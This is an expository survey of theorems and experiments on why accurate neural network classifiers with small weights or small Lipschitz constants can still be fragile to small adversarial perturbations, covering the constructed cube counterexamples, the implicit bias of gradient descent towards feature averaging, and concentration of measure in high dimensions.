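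The score is steepest where every coordinate lies beyond a face of the cube. Each coordinate then contributes a slope of β, so the Lipschitz constant is β√n. Reducing β from 1 to 0.001 lowers this constant from 1.414 to 0.001414 for n = 2, and from 3.162 to 0.003162 for n = 10. For n = 10, the sum of the squared first-layer weights falls from 20 to 0.00002. At the corner of the square, the perturbation (0.01, −0.02) lowers the score by 0.00001 instead of 0.01, but it still changes the decision. The fraction of directions that change the decision remains 3/4 for n = 2 and 1,023/1,024 for n = 10.

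An orthogonality constraint on the hidden layer does not exclude the network either. The first layer's weight matrix W satisfies WᵀW = 2β²I. When β = 1/√2, WᵀW is the identity matrix, so the penalty used for Parseval networks is zero.

### A stable twin with the same weights

To repair the network, it is enough to move every face of the tested cube outwards by ε/(2√n). Write κ for the common scale of the weights, which was β above. The fragile network and its stable twin then have the scores

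f(x) = −κ · Σ max(0, |xᵢ| − 1/√n),

f̃(x) = −κ · Σ max(0, |xᵢ| − (1 + ε/2)/√n).

Every vertex lies ε/(2√n) inside the twin's decision boundary, and every point of class 0 lies more than ε/(2√n) outside it, so no perturbation shorter than ε/(2√n) can change the twin's decision. This is the second part of the theorem, and it holds for every point the distribution can produce, not only those in a finite sample.

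The two networks have the same architecture and weights, and only their hidden biases differ, by κε/(2√n). Since κ can be any positive number, this difference can be arbitrarily small or large. For n = 10, ε = 1 and κ = 0.001, it is 0.00016. A stable and an unstable network can therefore be very close together, which Bastounis and colleagues find striking. The closeness comes only from the scale of the parameters. With ε = 1, the twin's biases are 50% larger than those of the fragile network at every κ.

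The training loss does not favour the twin over the fragile network. The theorem covers every loss function that is zero exactly when the decision matches the label, and both networks have zero loss on the training and test data. A penalty on the weights does not favour the twin either, because the two networks have identical weights. Some implementations of weight decay also penalise the biases, which favours the fragile network at equal κ. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, the squared biases sum to 2 for the fragile network and 4.5 for the twin.

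The certificate does not distinguish the two networks either. Both have the Lipschitz constant κ√n, because moving the faces does not change the slopes outside them. Both also have a score of exactly zero at every vertex, because in the fragile network the vertex lies on the faces, and in the twin it lies within them, where all hidden units are zero. The certificate is therefore zero for both networks. The robust radius is zero for the fragile network but ε/(2√n) for the twin, so the twin's certificate is correct but gives no information about its stability.

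Local analysis can distinguish the two networks. All the twin's hidden units output zero within a ball of radius ε/(2√n) around a vertex, so its score and decision are constant there. In the fragile network, hidden units become active at arbitrarily small distances from the same vertex.

Bastounis and colleagues remark that small Lipschitz constants can make the problem worse. The formulas support this only in the narrow sense that lowering κ brings the parameters of the two networks closer together. It does not change any robust radius.

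### Stability on the available data may not last

The third part of the theorem shows that the stable twin fails on other data distributions. If the class 1 points move outwards to the vertices of the twin's own cube, the twin still classifies every point correctly, but its boundary runs through half of the data, so it fails just as the fragile network did on the original data.

Bastounis and colleagues also consider a mixed case in which only k of the 2^n vertices move outwards. Each new data point is one of these with probability k/2^(n+1). The chance that none of them appears among M training and test points is

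(1 − k/2^(n+1))^M.

With n = 10, k = 1 and M = 1,000, this probability is 61%. In that event, the network is stable at every available point and a correct stability test would confirm this, but one possible future input lies exactly on the boundary. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a reliable check needs a number of data points that grows exponentially with n.

This conclusion holds if the aim is to rule out every possible failure. But a failure that a large random sample is likely to miss must be rare. A sample of 1,000 points has an even chance of containing no unstable inputs only if the probability of an unstable input is below 0.07%. The construction is therefore not an example of a network that is stable on a large random sample but unstable on a sizeable share of later data from the same source.

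### Data on the decision boundary

The fragile network fails because its boundary passes through data points. Bastounis and colleagues give the same explanation, that the algorithm has to produce a boundary without any information that the data lie directly on it. The distribution and the network were designed together to make this happen. Real images do not usually lie exactly on a trained network's boundary, so the theorem is best read as a counterexample to the general claim that correct decisions, small weights and a small Lipschitz constant together imply stability. It does not estimate how often trained networks fail.

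The theorem also does not show that training would find the fragile network. Its losses compare the label with the thresholded decision, which is constant on either side of the boundary, so their gradient is zero there. In practice, training uses a loss computed from the score, such as cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is log 2 at each vertex because the score there is zero, and it falls if the score becomes positive.

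The fragile network is a minimum of the theorem's loss but not of cross-entropy. Suppose n = 10, ε = 1 and κ = 1, and all of class 0 lies at (1, 0, …, 0), where the fragile network's score is −0.684. If training may add a bias c to the output, the derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to c is −0.082 at c = 0, so the first step of gradient descent raises c and moves the boundary away from the vertices. With κ = 0.001 the derivative is almost a thousand times smaller, but a thousandth of the output bias then gives the same robust radius.

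Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) describe it as an open question in *The Price of Robustness* whether gradient descent generally favours stable networks. They trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. Although training accuracy was almost the same, the average distance at which an attack changed the decision generally grew with width. Standard weight norms did not follow test accuracy in a comparable way. These networks were not fragile twins in the theorem's sense, but they illustrate its practical implication that a nearly perfect fit to the training data does not determine the robust radius.

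### Class separation does not help, but a relative score margin does

Bastounis and colleagues write that requiring a non-zero margin between the classes does not alleviate the problem. "Margin" here means the separation between the classes, which is already non-zero in the cube data.

Requiring a positive certificate (the ratio of score margin to Lipschitz constant) at every training point does exclude the fragile network, because its boundary passes through data points and its score there is zero at every scale. The requirement also excludes the stable twin in its present form, which has a score of zero at the vertices too. However, a stable network with the same architecture can meet the requirement. Adding an output bias of κε/(2√n) to the fragile network makes the score positive at every vertex and keeps it negative at every point of class 0. The certificate is then at least ε/(2n) at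 every data point.

The table compares the three networks for n = 10, ε = 1 and κ = 1, again with all of class 0 at (1, 0, …, 0). Only the scores and the Lipschitz constant in the table depend on κ.

| | Fragile network | Stable twin | Fragile network with output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the vertices | 0 | 0 | 0.158 |
| Score at (1, 0, …, 0) | −0.684 | −0.526 | −0.526 |
| Lipschitz constant | 3.162 | 3.162 | 3.162 |
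| Certificate at the vertices | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| Robust radius at the vertices | 0 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| Robust radius at (1, 0, …, 0) | 0.684 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Average certificate | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Average robust radius | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.288 |

The requirement has to hold at each point, not just on average, because an average can hide the failure of a whole class. The fragile network has a larger average certificate than its stable counterpart and exactly the same average robust radius, since class 0 gains the distance that class 1 loses by being so close to the boundary. Von Berg and colleagues use both averages as measures of stability, and took the average robust radius from earlier work by David Liu and Anders Hansen. Liu and Hansen's *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (2025) offers a new view of stability in place of the usual reliance on the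 Lipschitz constant.

Von Berg and colleagues also point out that the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant depends on which score represents a given set of decisions. For the twin's decisions, the signed distance to the boundary would give a certificate of 0.158 at the vertices instead of zero. No continuous score can give a positive certificate for the fragile network's decisions at the vertices, because the robust radius there is zero.

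### An earlier theorem about networks of fixed size

In the cube construction, a stable network exists in the same architecture, but an earlier theorem describes tasks for which none does. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) let the correct label depend only on the first coordinate x₁, which is divided into stripes of alternating classes that get narrower towards zero. In the data, however, the second coordinate x₂ is zero for one class and a tiny number δ for the other, so x₂ alone is enough to identify the class of every data point.

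A network can then compute x₂/δ without using the stripes, and this value is 0 for one class and 1 for the other. This takes a single weight of 1/δ and gives perfect accuracy on training and test data. But changing x₂ by δ reverses the decision, and δ can be far smaller than the width of any stripe that contains data. The score x₂ − δ/2 gives the same decisions without the large weight. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its robust radius is only δ/2 at each point.

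A small network has no stable alternative. Along a straight line, the score of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces. If its hidden layers have N₁, …, N_(K−1) units, there are at most

(N₁ + 1) · (N₂ + 1) · … · (N_(K−1) + 1)

pieces. On each piece the score only rises, only falls or stays constant, so it can cross the threshold at most once. Now set x₂ to zero at every data point, which takes a perturbation of at most δ. All the points lie on one line and their labels alternate. If they outnumber the pieces by a large enough factor, the network must misclassify some of them.

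For random data, the theorem guarantees q unstable points when the number of training and test points exceeds a constant times the product above, multiplied by q and raised to the power 3/2. The same perturbation of at most two coordinates is enough for all these points. A larger network that follows the stripes is accurate and stable, though the radius for which the theorem guarantees this shrinks with the fourth power of the size of the data set.

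Since the result applies to every network of the given size, it does not matter how training chooses among them. In the journal version, *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2025), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić stress that neither regularised loss functions nor adversarial training can help as long as the architecture is fixed. (Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has already altered.)

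This conclusion has limited practical weight because the theorem requires so much data. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the product is about a million, and the theorem applies only with on the order of a billion data points, up to an unspecified constant. For ten such layers, it requires about 10⁴⁵. Deep networks of ordinary size have far more possible pieces than any data set has points, so the theorem does not rule out their being both accurate and stable.

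Von Berg and colleagues prove a related result without such artificial data. They assume that the labels are noisy and that the data are spread out so that smooth functions stay close to their average. For a network to fit the noise and still have a large average robust radius, its number of parameters must then be on the order of the number of data points times the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 coordinates each, this would be about 150 million, though it could be much lower if the images vary in fewer dimensions. As in the work of Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, the obstacle is the size of the network, and shrinking the weights does not remove that obstacle.

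A second theorem in the paper by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić concerns algorithms that can read their training data to any finite precision but not exactly. They prove that for some training sets a network with minimal loss exists, but no such algorithm, even a randomised one, can reliably compute that network's outputs on the training data. For any success rate above one half, the algorithm falls short of that rate on some training set.

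### Fragility that random noise does not reveal

The fragile cube network's instability would be easy to detect. The loss does not reveal it, but adding random noise to a vertex just once nearly always changes the decision. Trained image classifiers behave in the opposite way, according to a later study by several members of the same group. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In the median case, the networks classified 95.8% of the test pictures correctly, and a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures.

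For each picture on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the adversarial perturbation's length. At least one of the 2,000 changed the decision for only 0.17% of these pictures when the radius was twice that length, for 2.6% when it was five times, and for 41% when it was ten times. For ResNet50, a standard network trained on the much larger pictures of ImageNet, the attack worked on 94% of the test pictures, but random perturbations of up to ten times the adversarial length changed the decision for only 2.5%.

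Their explanation starts with a point at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. If a random perturbation comes from a ball of radius δ > ε, the probability that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

This falls exponentially with the number of coordinates n, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the direction to the boundary. At a vertex of the cube, by contrast, the boundary has n faces, and a random step has to stay behind all of them to avoid crossing it.

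The formula does not match the experiments closely. For CIFAR-10 pictures and a ball of ten times the adversarial length, it gives a probability of at most one in ten million per perturbation. Trying 2,000 perturbations should therefore succeed for at most about one picture in 5,000, but in the experiments it succeeded for 41%. Either the boundaries are far from flat, or the attack did not find the shortest perturbation. If the true robust radius were half the length that the attack found, the bound would rise to about 1% per perturbation.

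Sutton and colleagues also study how the gap between the classes affects whether random noise reveals instability. They draw the two classes from two halves of a ball, with the flat sides facing each other and the decision boundary midway between them. If there is any fixed gap between the halves, the chance that noise of a given size changes a decision tends to zero as n grows. If the halves touch, that chance stays above roughly one in eight in high dimensions for noise drawn from a ball as large as the original. Random tests can therefore miss adversarial instability even when the gap is small. They detect it in the cube network because there is no such gap between class 1 and the decision boundary.

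The score in this model can be a single coordinate, x₁, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Sutton and colleagues therefore describe their model as one way adversarial examples can arise without large gradients. In a related model of two overlapping balls, most points also lie close to the boundary, although the classifier is almost always correct in high dimensions.

Adding noise did not work well either. When Sutton and colleagues added large random perturbations to the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks lost much of their accuracy and remained about as vulnerable to attack. For the cube data, Bastounis and colleagues suggest adversarial training, but caution that checking every point in a ball around each input can be overwhelming when n is large. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin acknowledge a gap between rigorous results of this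 kind and practical computation, and expect later theorems to use more realistic assumptions that are easier to verify.

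## Why the smallest weights that fit the data can give a fragile classifier

The fragile cube network and its stable counterpart have identical weights, so a penalty on the weights is the same for both. For other data, the penalty favours fragile networks over stable ones. One hidden unit that responds weakly to many data points needs less weight than many units that each respond to a single point, but it makes the score sensitive to changes in many directions at once.

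### Two networks for 100 perpendicular inputs

Suppose we have 100 inputs x₁, …, x₁₀₀ in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all perpendicular to one another, with 50 in each class. Any two inputs are √2 · 100, or about 141.4, apart. This is the class separation, so no classifier can give every point a robust radius above half of it, or about 70.7.

Network A has one ReLU unit per class, whose input weights are the sum of that class's points divided by 10,000:

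f_A(x) = max(0, u₊ · x) − max(0, u₋ · x).

Network B has one unit per point, with the label yᵢ (+1 or −1) as its output weight:

f_B(x) = Σ yᵢ · max(0, 2(xᵢ · x)/10,000 − 1).

The dot product of a data point with itself is 10,000, and with any other data point it is zero. So at a point of class +1, u₊ · x is 1 and u₋ · x is 0, which gives A a score of 1. In B, the point's own unit outputs 2 − 1 = 1 and the other 99 output max(0, −1) = 0, so B's score is also 1. Both networks score −1 at the points of class −1. They therefore have the same score margins and training losses.

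We can compare the weights one unit at a time. If a unit has input weights w and output weight v, and the scale is balanced between the two layers, its squared weights sum to 2‖w‖ · |v|. The sum of ‖w‖ · |v| over all units therefore measures how much weight a network needs, excluding biases. In A, u₊ is a sum of 50 perpendicular vectors of length 0.01, so its length is √50 · 0.01 = 0.0707, and the sum over the two units is 0.14. In B, each unit has input weights of length 0.02, and the sum over 100 units is 2.

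A's score is steepest where both units are active. The gradient there is u₊ − u₋, which combines 100 perpendicular vectors of length 0.01, so A's Lipschitz constant is √100 · 0.01 = 0.1. B's score is steepest where all 100 units are active, for example at the sum of all the data points. B's Lipschitz constant is √100 · 0.02 = 0.2.

One attack on A at a point of class +1 subtracts 1% of every point in class +1 and adds 1% of every point in class −1. These are 100 perpendicular steps of length 1, so the perturbation has length √100 = 10. It lowers the first unit's output from 1 to 0.5 and raises the second's from 0 to 0.5, which brings the score to zero. The certificate is 1/0.1 = 10, so no shorter perturbation can do this, and A's robust radius is exactly 10.

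The same attack hardly affects B. The other 99 units stay at zero until the perturbation has moved at least 50 towards one of their points. The output of the point's own unit falls by at most 0.02 per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero before a distance of 50. B's robust radius is therefore 50, if a score of exactly zero counts as a failure. To reverse the score's sign, an attacker has to move 50 away from the point and 50 towards a point of the other class. These moves are perpendicular, so the total distance is 70.7, the most the class separation allows.

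| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the data points | ±1 | ±1 |
| Weight cost | 0.14 | 2 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Certificate from this constant | 10 | 5 |
| Local constant near the data points | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Robust radius | 10 | 50 |

A has smaller weights, a smaller global Lipschitz constant and a larger ratio of score margin to that constant than B, yet its robust radius is a fifth of B's. B's constant of 0.2 comes from a region almost 500 away from the nearest data point, so it does not reduce B's robust radius.

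### Averaging saves weight and adds up weak directions

An intermediate network shows where the saving comes from. Give each point its own unit with weights xᵢ/10,000 and no bias. The scores at the data are still ±1, and the cost is 100 · 0.01 = 1. Now merge the 50 units of each class into one by adding their weight vectors. The scores at the data points do not change, but the cost of each class falls from 0.5 to 0.07, because the length of a sum of perpendicular vectors grows only with the square root of their number. B departs from the intermediate network in the other direction. A bias of −1 keeps each unit silent at the other points, and the weights then have to double to bring the score back to 1. (If the penalty includes the biases, B's cost rises from 2 to about 100, while A has no biases to pay for.)

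The square root that lets A average with small weights also makes it fragile. Moving along any one of the 100 data directions changes A's score by only 0.01 per unit of distance, less than the slope of a single unit in B. But the changes add up across directions, and because the directions are perpendicular, a step of length 1 along each of them changes the score by 1 while moving the input a distance of only 10.

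For m perpendicular points of length R, half in each class, the averaging network A has a weight size of √(2m)/R and a robust radius of R/√m, while B has a weight size of 2m/R and a robust radius of R/2. With one point per class and R = 100, A's radius is 70.7, the best possible, so A becomes fragile only as the number of points grows.

No network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases can reach a margin of 1 on these data with a smaller weight penalty than A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the outputs of a unit with input weights w at 50 perpendicular points of length 100 sum to at most √50 · 100 · ‖w‖. The outputs for each class must sum to at least 50, so each class adds at least 50/(√50 · 100) = 0.0707 to the penalty. If biases are allowed and not penalised, a single unit with a large bias can act as the linear score (u₊ − u₋) · x throughout the region of the data. This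 reduces the penalty to 0.1, but the robust radius is again 10.

For a linear score, small weights indicate stability. The certificate is exact, so minimising ‖w‖ at a fixed margin maximises the smallest radius. The belief that small weights are safe probably comes partly from this case. That belief fails for A and B because B is not linear and its units can switch off.

A hard cap on the weights leads to the same choice as a penalty. With a budget of 2, A's scores can reach ±14.1, giving a cross-entropy of less than a millionth, while B's can reach only ±1, giving a cross-entropy of 0.31.

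### Training drifts towards small norms without a penalty

Training can be biased towards one solution over others that fit the data equally well, even when no term in the loss favours it. Researchers call this implicit bias, and for a large family of networks it resembles a norm penalty.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, build on a theorem that Lyu and Li and then Ji and Telgarsky had established. The theorem concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and homogeneous networks, where multiplying all parameters by α multiplies the score by a fixed power of α. ReLU networks with one hidden layer are homogeneous, with power 2. Suppose that training with the logistic loss (the two-class cross-entropy) or the exponential loss reaches a point where the loss is small enough that every training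 point is on the correct side. From then on the loss tends to zero and the parameter vector θ grows without limit, but its direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Intuitively, once the classifier labels every training point correctly, the loss depends mostly on the smallest score margin and falls exponentially as that margin grows. The loss falls fastest in the directions that add the most margin per unit of norm.

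A stationary solution satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions), but it need not be a global or even a local minimum. Under these conditions, each unit's input weights must be a combination of training points whose margin is exactly 1, and its bias must be the sum of the coefficients in that combination. A unit of B has a positive coefficient for its own point and none for the others, so its bias would have to be positive. Its bias is −1, so gradient flow cannot converge to B.

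How close training comes to the minimum norm depends on the width of the network. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) studied regression with the squared loss on n perpendicular inputs. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow from a very small starting point reaches the minimum-norm solution if the number of hidden units is exponential in n, but very probably misses it in narrower networks. Town and colleagues prove that with a width between roughly log n and an exponential bound, the squared norm of the learned weights grows like √n, within a constant factor of the minimum.

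Their proof follows the training path. The loss stays on a plateau until one unit suddenly grows and fits all the remaining points to which it responds, and then the next plateau begins. Each unit's weights are therefore a sum over a group of points. A network with a unit for every point would have a squared norm proportional to n instead of √n. The result places the squared norm of trained networks much closer to A's than to B's, but it does not cover robust radii. For inputs that are high-dimensional but not exactly perpendicular, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) characterises the learned solution for models with one or two units and quantifies its relation to the minimum-norm solution.

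### One perturbation for every data point

Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point of the minimum-norm problem is fragile on suitable data. They assume m training points of length √d in d dimensions. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points, then m may be at most

(d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Each class must contain at least a share c of the points. Then, for a network with one hidden layer of any width, there is a single vector z, a positive multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, such that subtracting it from any point of class +1 lowers the score from 1 to −1 or less. Adding it to any point of class −1 has the opposite effect. The length of z is at most a constant times

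√(d / (c²m)).

In the example above, d = 10,000, m = 100 and c = ½, so this expression equals 20. That is exactly how far an attacker must move an input to change A's score from 1 to −1.

The proof first shows that every training point has a margin of exactly 1. It then moves a point of class +1 along −z. Each unit's weights are a combination of nearly perpendicular training points, so the inputs to units with positive output weights fall or stay the same, while the inputs to units with negative output weights rise. The units with negative output weights must be strong enough to produce a score of −1 at every point of the other class, so their combined response eventually outweighs that of the other units.

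Stable networks exist for the same data. If no inner product between two distinct points exceeds qd, for some q < 1, a network with one unit per point classifies every point correctly and has a robust radius above (1 − q)√d/4. When the points are perpendicular, this construction gives network B, and the proof guarantees a radius of 25, half the actual value.

The direction of z depends only on the training set, so the same direction works for every point and every network that gradient flow can converge to. Vardi and colleagues connect this with the familiar observations that a single perturbation can change a real classifier's decisions on many images, and that perturbations found for one network often work on another.

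*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier theorem, which covered only training points and only small training sets. The data come from k clusters, with Gaussian noise around nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. Only the number of clusters has to be small compared with d. About k · (ln d)² training examples are enough for every stationary point to classify new examples almost perfectly. But adding or subtracting a single vector, depending on the class, changes the decision on almost all of them. The vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters.

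A stable network with one unit per cluster again exists, and its robust radius exceeds √d/8. If the clusters are tight, giving each input the label of its nearest training example would also be accurate and stable. The "double-edged sword" in the title refers to the bias, which protects the network from harmful overfitting, even with far more parameters than examples, but also makes it fragile.

### Feature averaging

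The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues show that the learned network is fragile, but don't describe it. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that when training starts from small weights, the learned network is essentially network A, which has one averaged direction per class. They show that for K tight clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, the critical attack size for this classifier is 1/√K. For 100 clusters with centres of length 100, this gives 10, as calculated above.

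Their explanation divides training into two phases. In the first, the weights are so small that the score is almost zero, and the units mainly change direction. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards the unweighted sum of the class +1 points that activate it, and away from that of the class −1 points that activate it. In the second phase, the units grow but keep their directions. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and ten clusters, the units with large weights aligned with the two class averages.

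Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a version of the conjecture for gradient descent with discrete steps. They fixed the output weights and trained only the hidden layer. After a finite number of steps, each hidden unit's weights are close to a common multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres. The network then classifies clean data almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls to nearly zero under perturbations of order √(d/k).

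Finite training time matters because convergence to a minimum-norm direction can be extremely slow. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two units and two data points, at −1 and +1. The minimum-norm direction puts the boundary at zero, the most stable position. Gradient descent approaches this direction, but for almost every starting point the error shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving it takes about t² steps in total. The limit is stable because each class has a single point, which leaves nothing to average, and the problem is the slow convergence. Li and colleagues' result, by contrast, does not need training to get near the limit, because the averaging appears early.

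### Changing what averaging costs

If averaging wins because it is cheap, then making it expensive should produce stable networks. Min and Vidal's remedy fits this reading. They replace ReLU by a polynomial version, in which a unit computes

v · max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals |v| · ‖w‖ · cos^p, up to the sign of v, where cos is the cosine of the angle between w and x (the output is zero if the cosine is negative). The average of 50 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/√50 with each of them. To score 1 on all 50 points, a single unit pointing along the average therefore needs |v| · ‖w‖ = 50^(p/2), while 50 separate units need a total of 50 for any p. With p = 1, the ordinary ReLU, the averaged unit needs only 7.1. The two totals are equal at p = 2, and at p = 3 the averaged unit needs 354.

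Min and Vidal conjectured that training with p of at least 3 (but not too large) would find the individual clusters. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves this for every p above 2, the value at which the comparison of weight norms reverses. The proof assumes the squared loss, tight clusters and a small, balanced starting point. The learned network resists perturbations of almost √2/2 times the length of the cluster centres, and no classifier can remain highly accurate once perturbations reach √2/2 times that length. Training uses no adversarial examples. In a simulation with 20 clusters, the polynomial network with p = 3 came close to the optimum, while ordinary ReLU networks with two and four layers, a network with tanh units and a linear classifier all remained fragile.

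More detailed labels can also remove the advantage of averaging. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the cluster of each input, then combined the cluster probabilities to decide between the two original classes. They proved that each unit then aligns with a single cluster and that the robust radius is of order √d, the best possible up to a constant. The labels alone do not guarantee this, because Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that identifies every cluster correctly, by adding the sum of the class's centres to each unit's own centre. With five clusters per class, the fragile network's weight vectors are 2.8 times as long as the stable network's for the same gap between the highest scores, so small weights go with stability on this task.

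### How far near-orthogonality limits the conclusion

Ordinary image data do not satisfy the assumptions of these theorems. Vardi and colleagues' condition allows only about d/3 training points in d dimensions, even if the points are exactly perpendicular. For CIFAR-10, that is 1,024 of the 50,000 training images. The limit is much lower for random points, because their inner products are not zero. In 10,000 dimensions, two random points of length 100 typically have an inner product of about 100 in absolute value, and the largest among a dozen such points is around 250, so the condition permits only about a dozen points.

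The cluster version allows any reasonable number of examples but requires far more dimensions than clusters. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, Frei and colleagues' inequality requires about 1.4 million dimensions for two clusters. When the noise is small enough that each cluster has a radius of about 1, 10,000 dimensions are enough for 26 clusters with perpendicular centres. Li and colleagues require the number of dimensions, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Such constants and exponents usually reflect the limits of the proof method, and the experiments suggest that averaging also occurs well outside these conditions, since Li and colleagues observed it with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

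Vardi and colleagues tested the theorem's limit on data set size by training networks on random points in up to d = 1,000 dimensions, with as many as d^1.5 points (about 32,000). At least 92% of the points ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the decision on all of these. Widths from 100 to 8,000 units gave almost the same result. They also extended the theorem to data sets of any size, provided that the points with a margin of exactly 1 satisfy the original conditions, which is hard to check before training. Random points with random labels lack the structure of images, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the result holds for larger data sets than that it holds for data with a different geometry.

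Evidence from real images is less direct. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, where each digit can act as a cluster. After centring, pictures of different digits have small or negative inner products, which roughly matches the theory. Robustness increased with p, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall. But the units did not learn individual digits. The polynomial networks were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, which has no hidden clusters of this kind, so something other than undoing the average must contribute. Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that learned from the original ten labels were more robust than those that learned from only two, as the theory predicts, though richer labels may help for other reasons.

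The assumption of perpendicular clusters may suit the internal features of a trained network better than raw pixels. Li and colleagues retrained the last layers of a ResNet18 on features from a pretrained network and found averaging in those layers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate cluster structure in such features to build classifiers with certified robustness.

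The effect is also limited in size. For K perpendicular clusters, averaging reduces the robust radius from √2/2 to 1/√K of the centres' length, a factor of √(K/2), which is only 2.2 for ten clusters. Since there can be at most d perpendicular centres in d dimensions, the factor for CIFAR-10 could not exceed about 39. Averaging over a handful of visual features could make a classifier several times more fragile than necessary, but a much larger loss of robustness would need an additional cause.

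## High-dimensional inputs lie close to the threshold of a smooth score

The number of input coordinates may itself be such a cause. In a space with many dimensions, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value at almost every point, an effect called concentration of measure. If the inputs fill such a space evenly and a smooth score divides them into two large classes, nearly all the scores lie close to the threshold and nearly all the inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not move the inputs away from the boundary.

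### Most points have almost the same score

Suppose that random inputs are spread evenly over the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, and that f is a 1-Lipschitz score with median M. One form of Lévy's inequality is

P(|f(x) − M| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−(d − 2)t²/(2d)).

For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have d = 3,072 coordinates, the right-hand side is about 5% at t = 2.7, so about 95% of the points have scores within roughly 2.7 of the median. The inputs have a norm of about 55, which puts opposite points on the sphere about 111 apart, so a 1-Lipschitz score could in principle vary by as much as 111.

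The score f(x) = x₁ shows why a smooth score is rarely far from its threshold on a high-dimensional sphere. The squares of the 3,072 coordinates add up to 3,072, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size, and 95% of the points have an x₁ between −1.96 and 1.96. The sphere contains a point with x₁ = 55, but almost none of the other points are near it.

If the threshold divides the sphere into two equal halves, it is the median score. The score margin and the certificate are then both at most 2.7 for about 95% of the inputs. A higher Lipschitz constant would allow larger margins but not larger certificates. A lower constant makes large margins less likely because it packs the scores more tightly around the threshold.

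### The distance to the boundary concentrates too

Lévy's inequality also bounds the robust radius itself, not only the certificate, when it is applied to the distance h(x) from x to the nearest point with decision −1. Like any distance to a fixed set, h is 1-Lipschitz, even if the network's score is not. It is zero on half of the sphere, so its median is zero, and it exceeds 2.7 on at most about 2.6% of the sphere. The same bound holds for the distance to the nearest point with decision +1. About 95% of the inputs therefore have a robust radius of at most 2.7, which is 5% of their norm.

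This argument does not use the network's score, so it applies to networks with small or large Lipschitz constants, and even to classifiers with no continuous score.

It also extends to regions much smaller than half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, among regions of a given size, a cap (the piece that a flat cut slices off) has the fewest points within any given distance of it. In high dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere is within about 4.0 of 95% of all points, and a cap that covers a millionth is within about 6.4. So if a classifier makes mistakes on even a tiny share of such inputs, most inputs are close to one it gets wrong.

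### Rare errors on two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes no mistakes and has a robust radius of 0.15 at every data point.

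A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without an error. An attack was then allowed to move points only along their own sphere, so the correct label never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

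Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit on this distance that holds for every model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Reducing errors by a factor of 100,000 thus little more than doubles the distance. They trained 60 networks of three architectures, the largest with 29 million parameters. As long as the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance stayed close to the limit.

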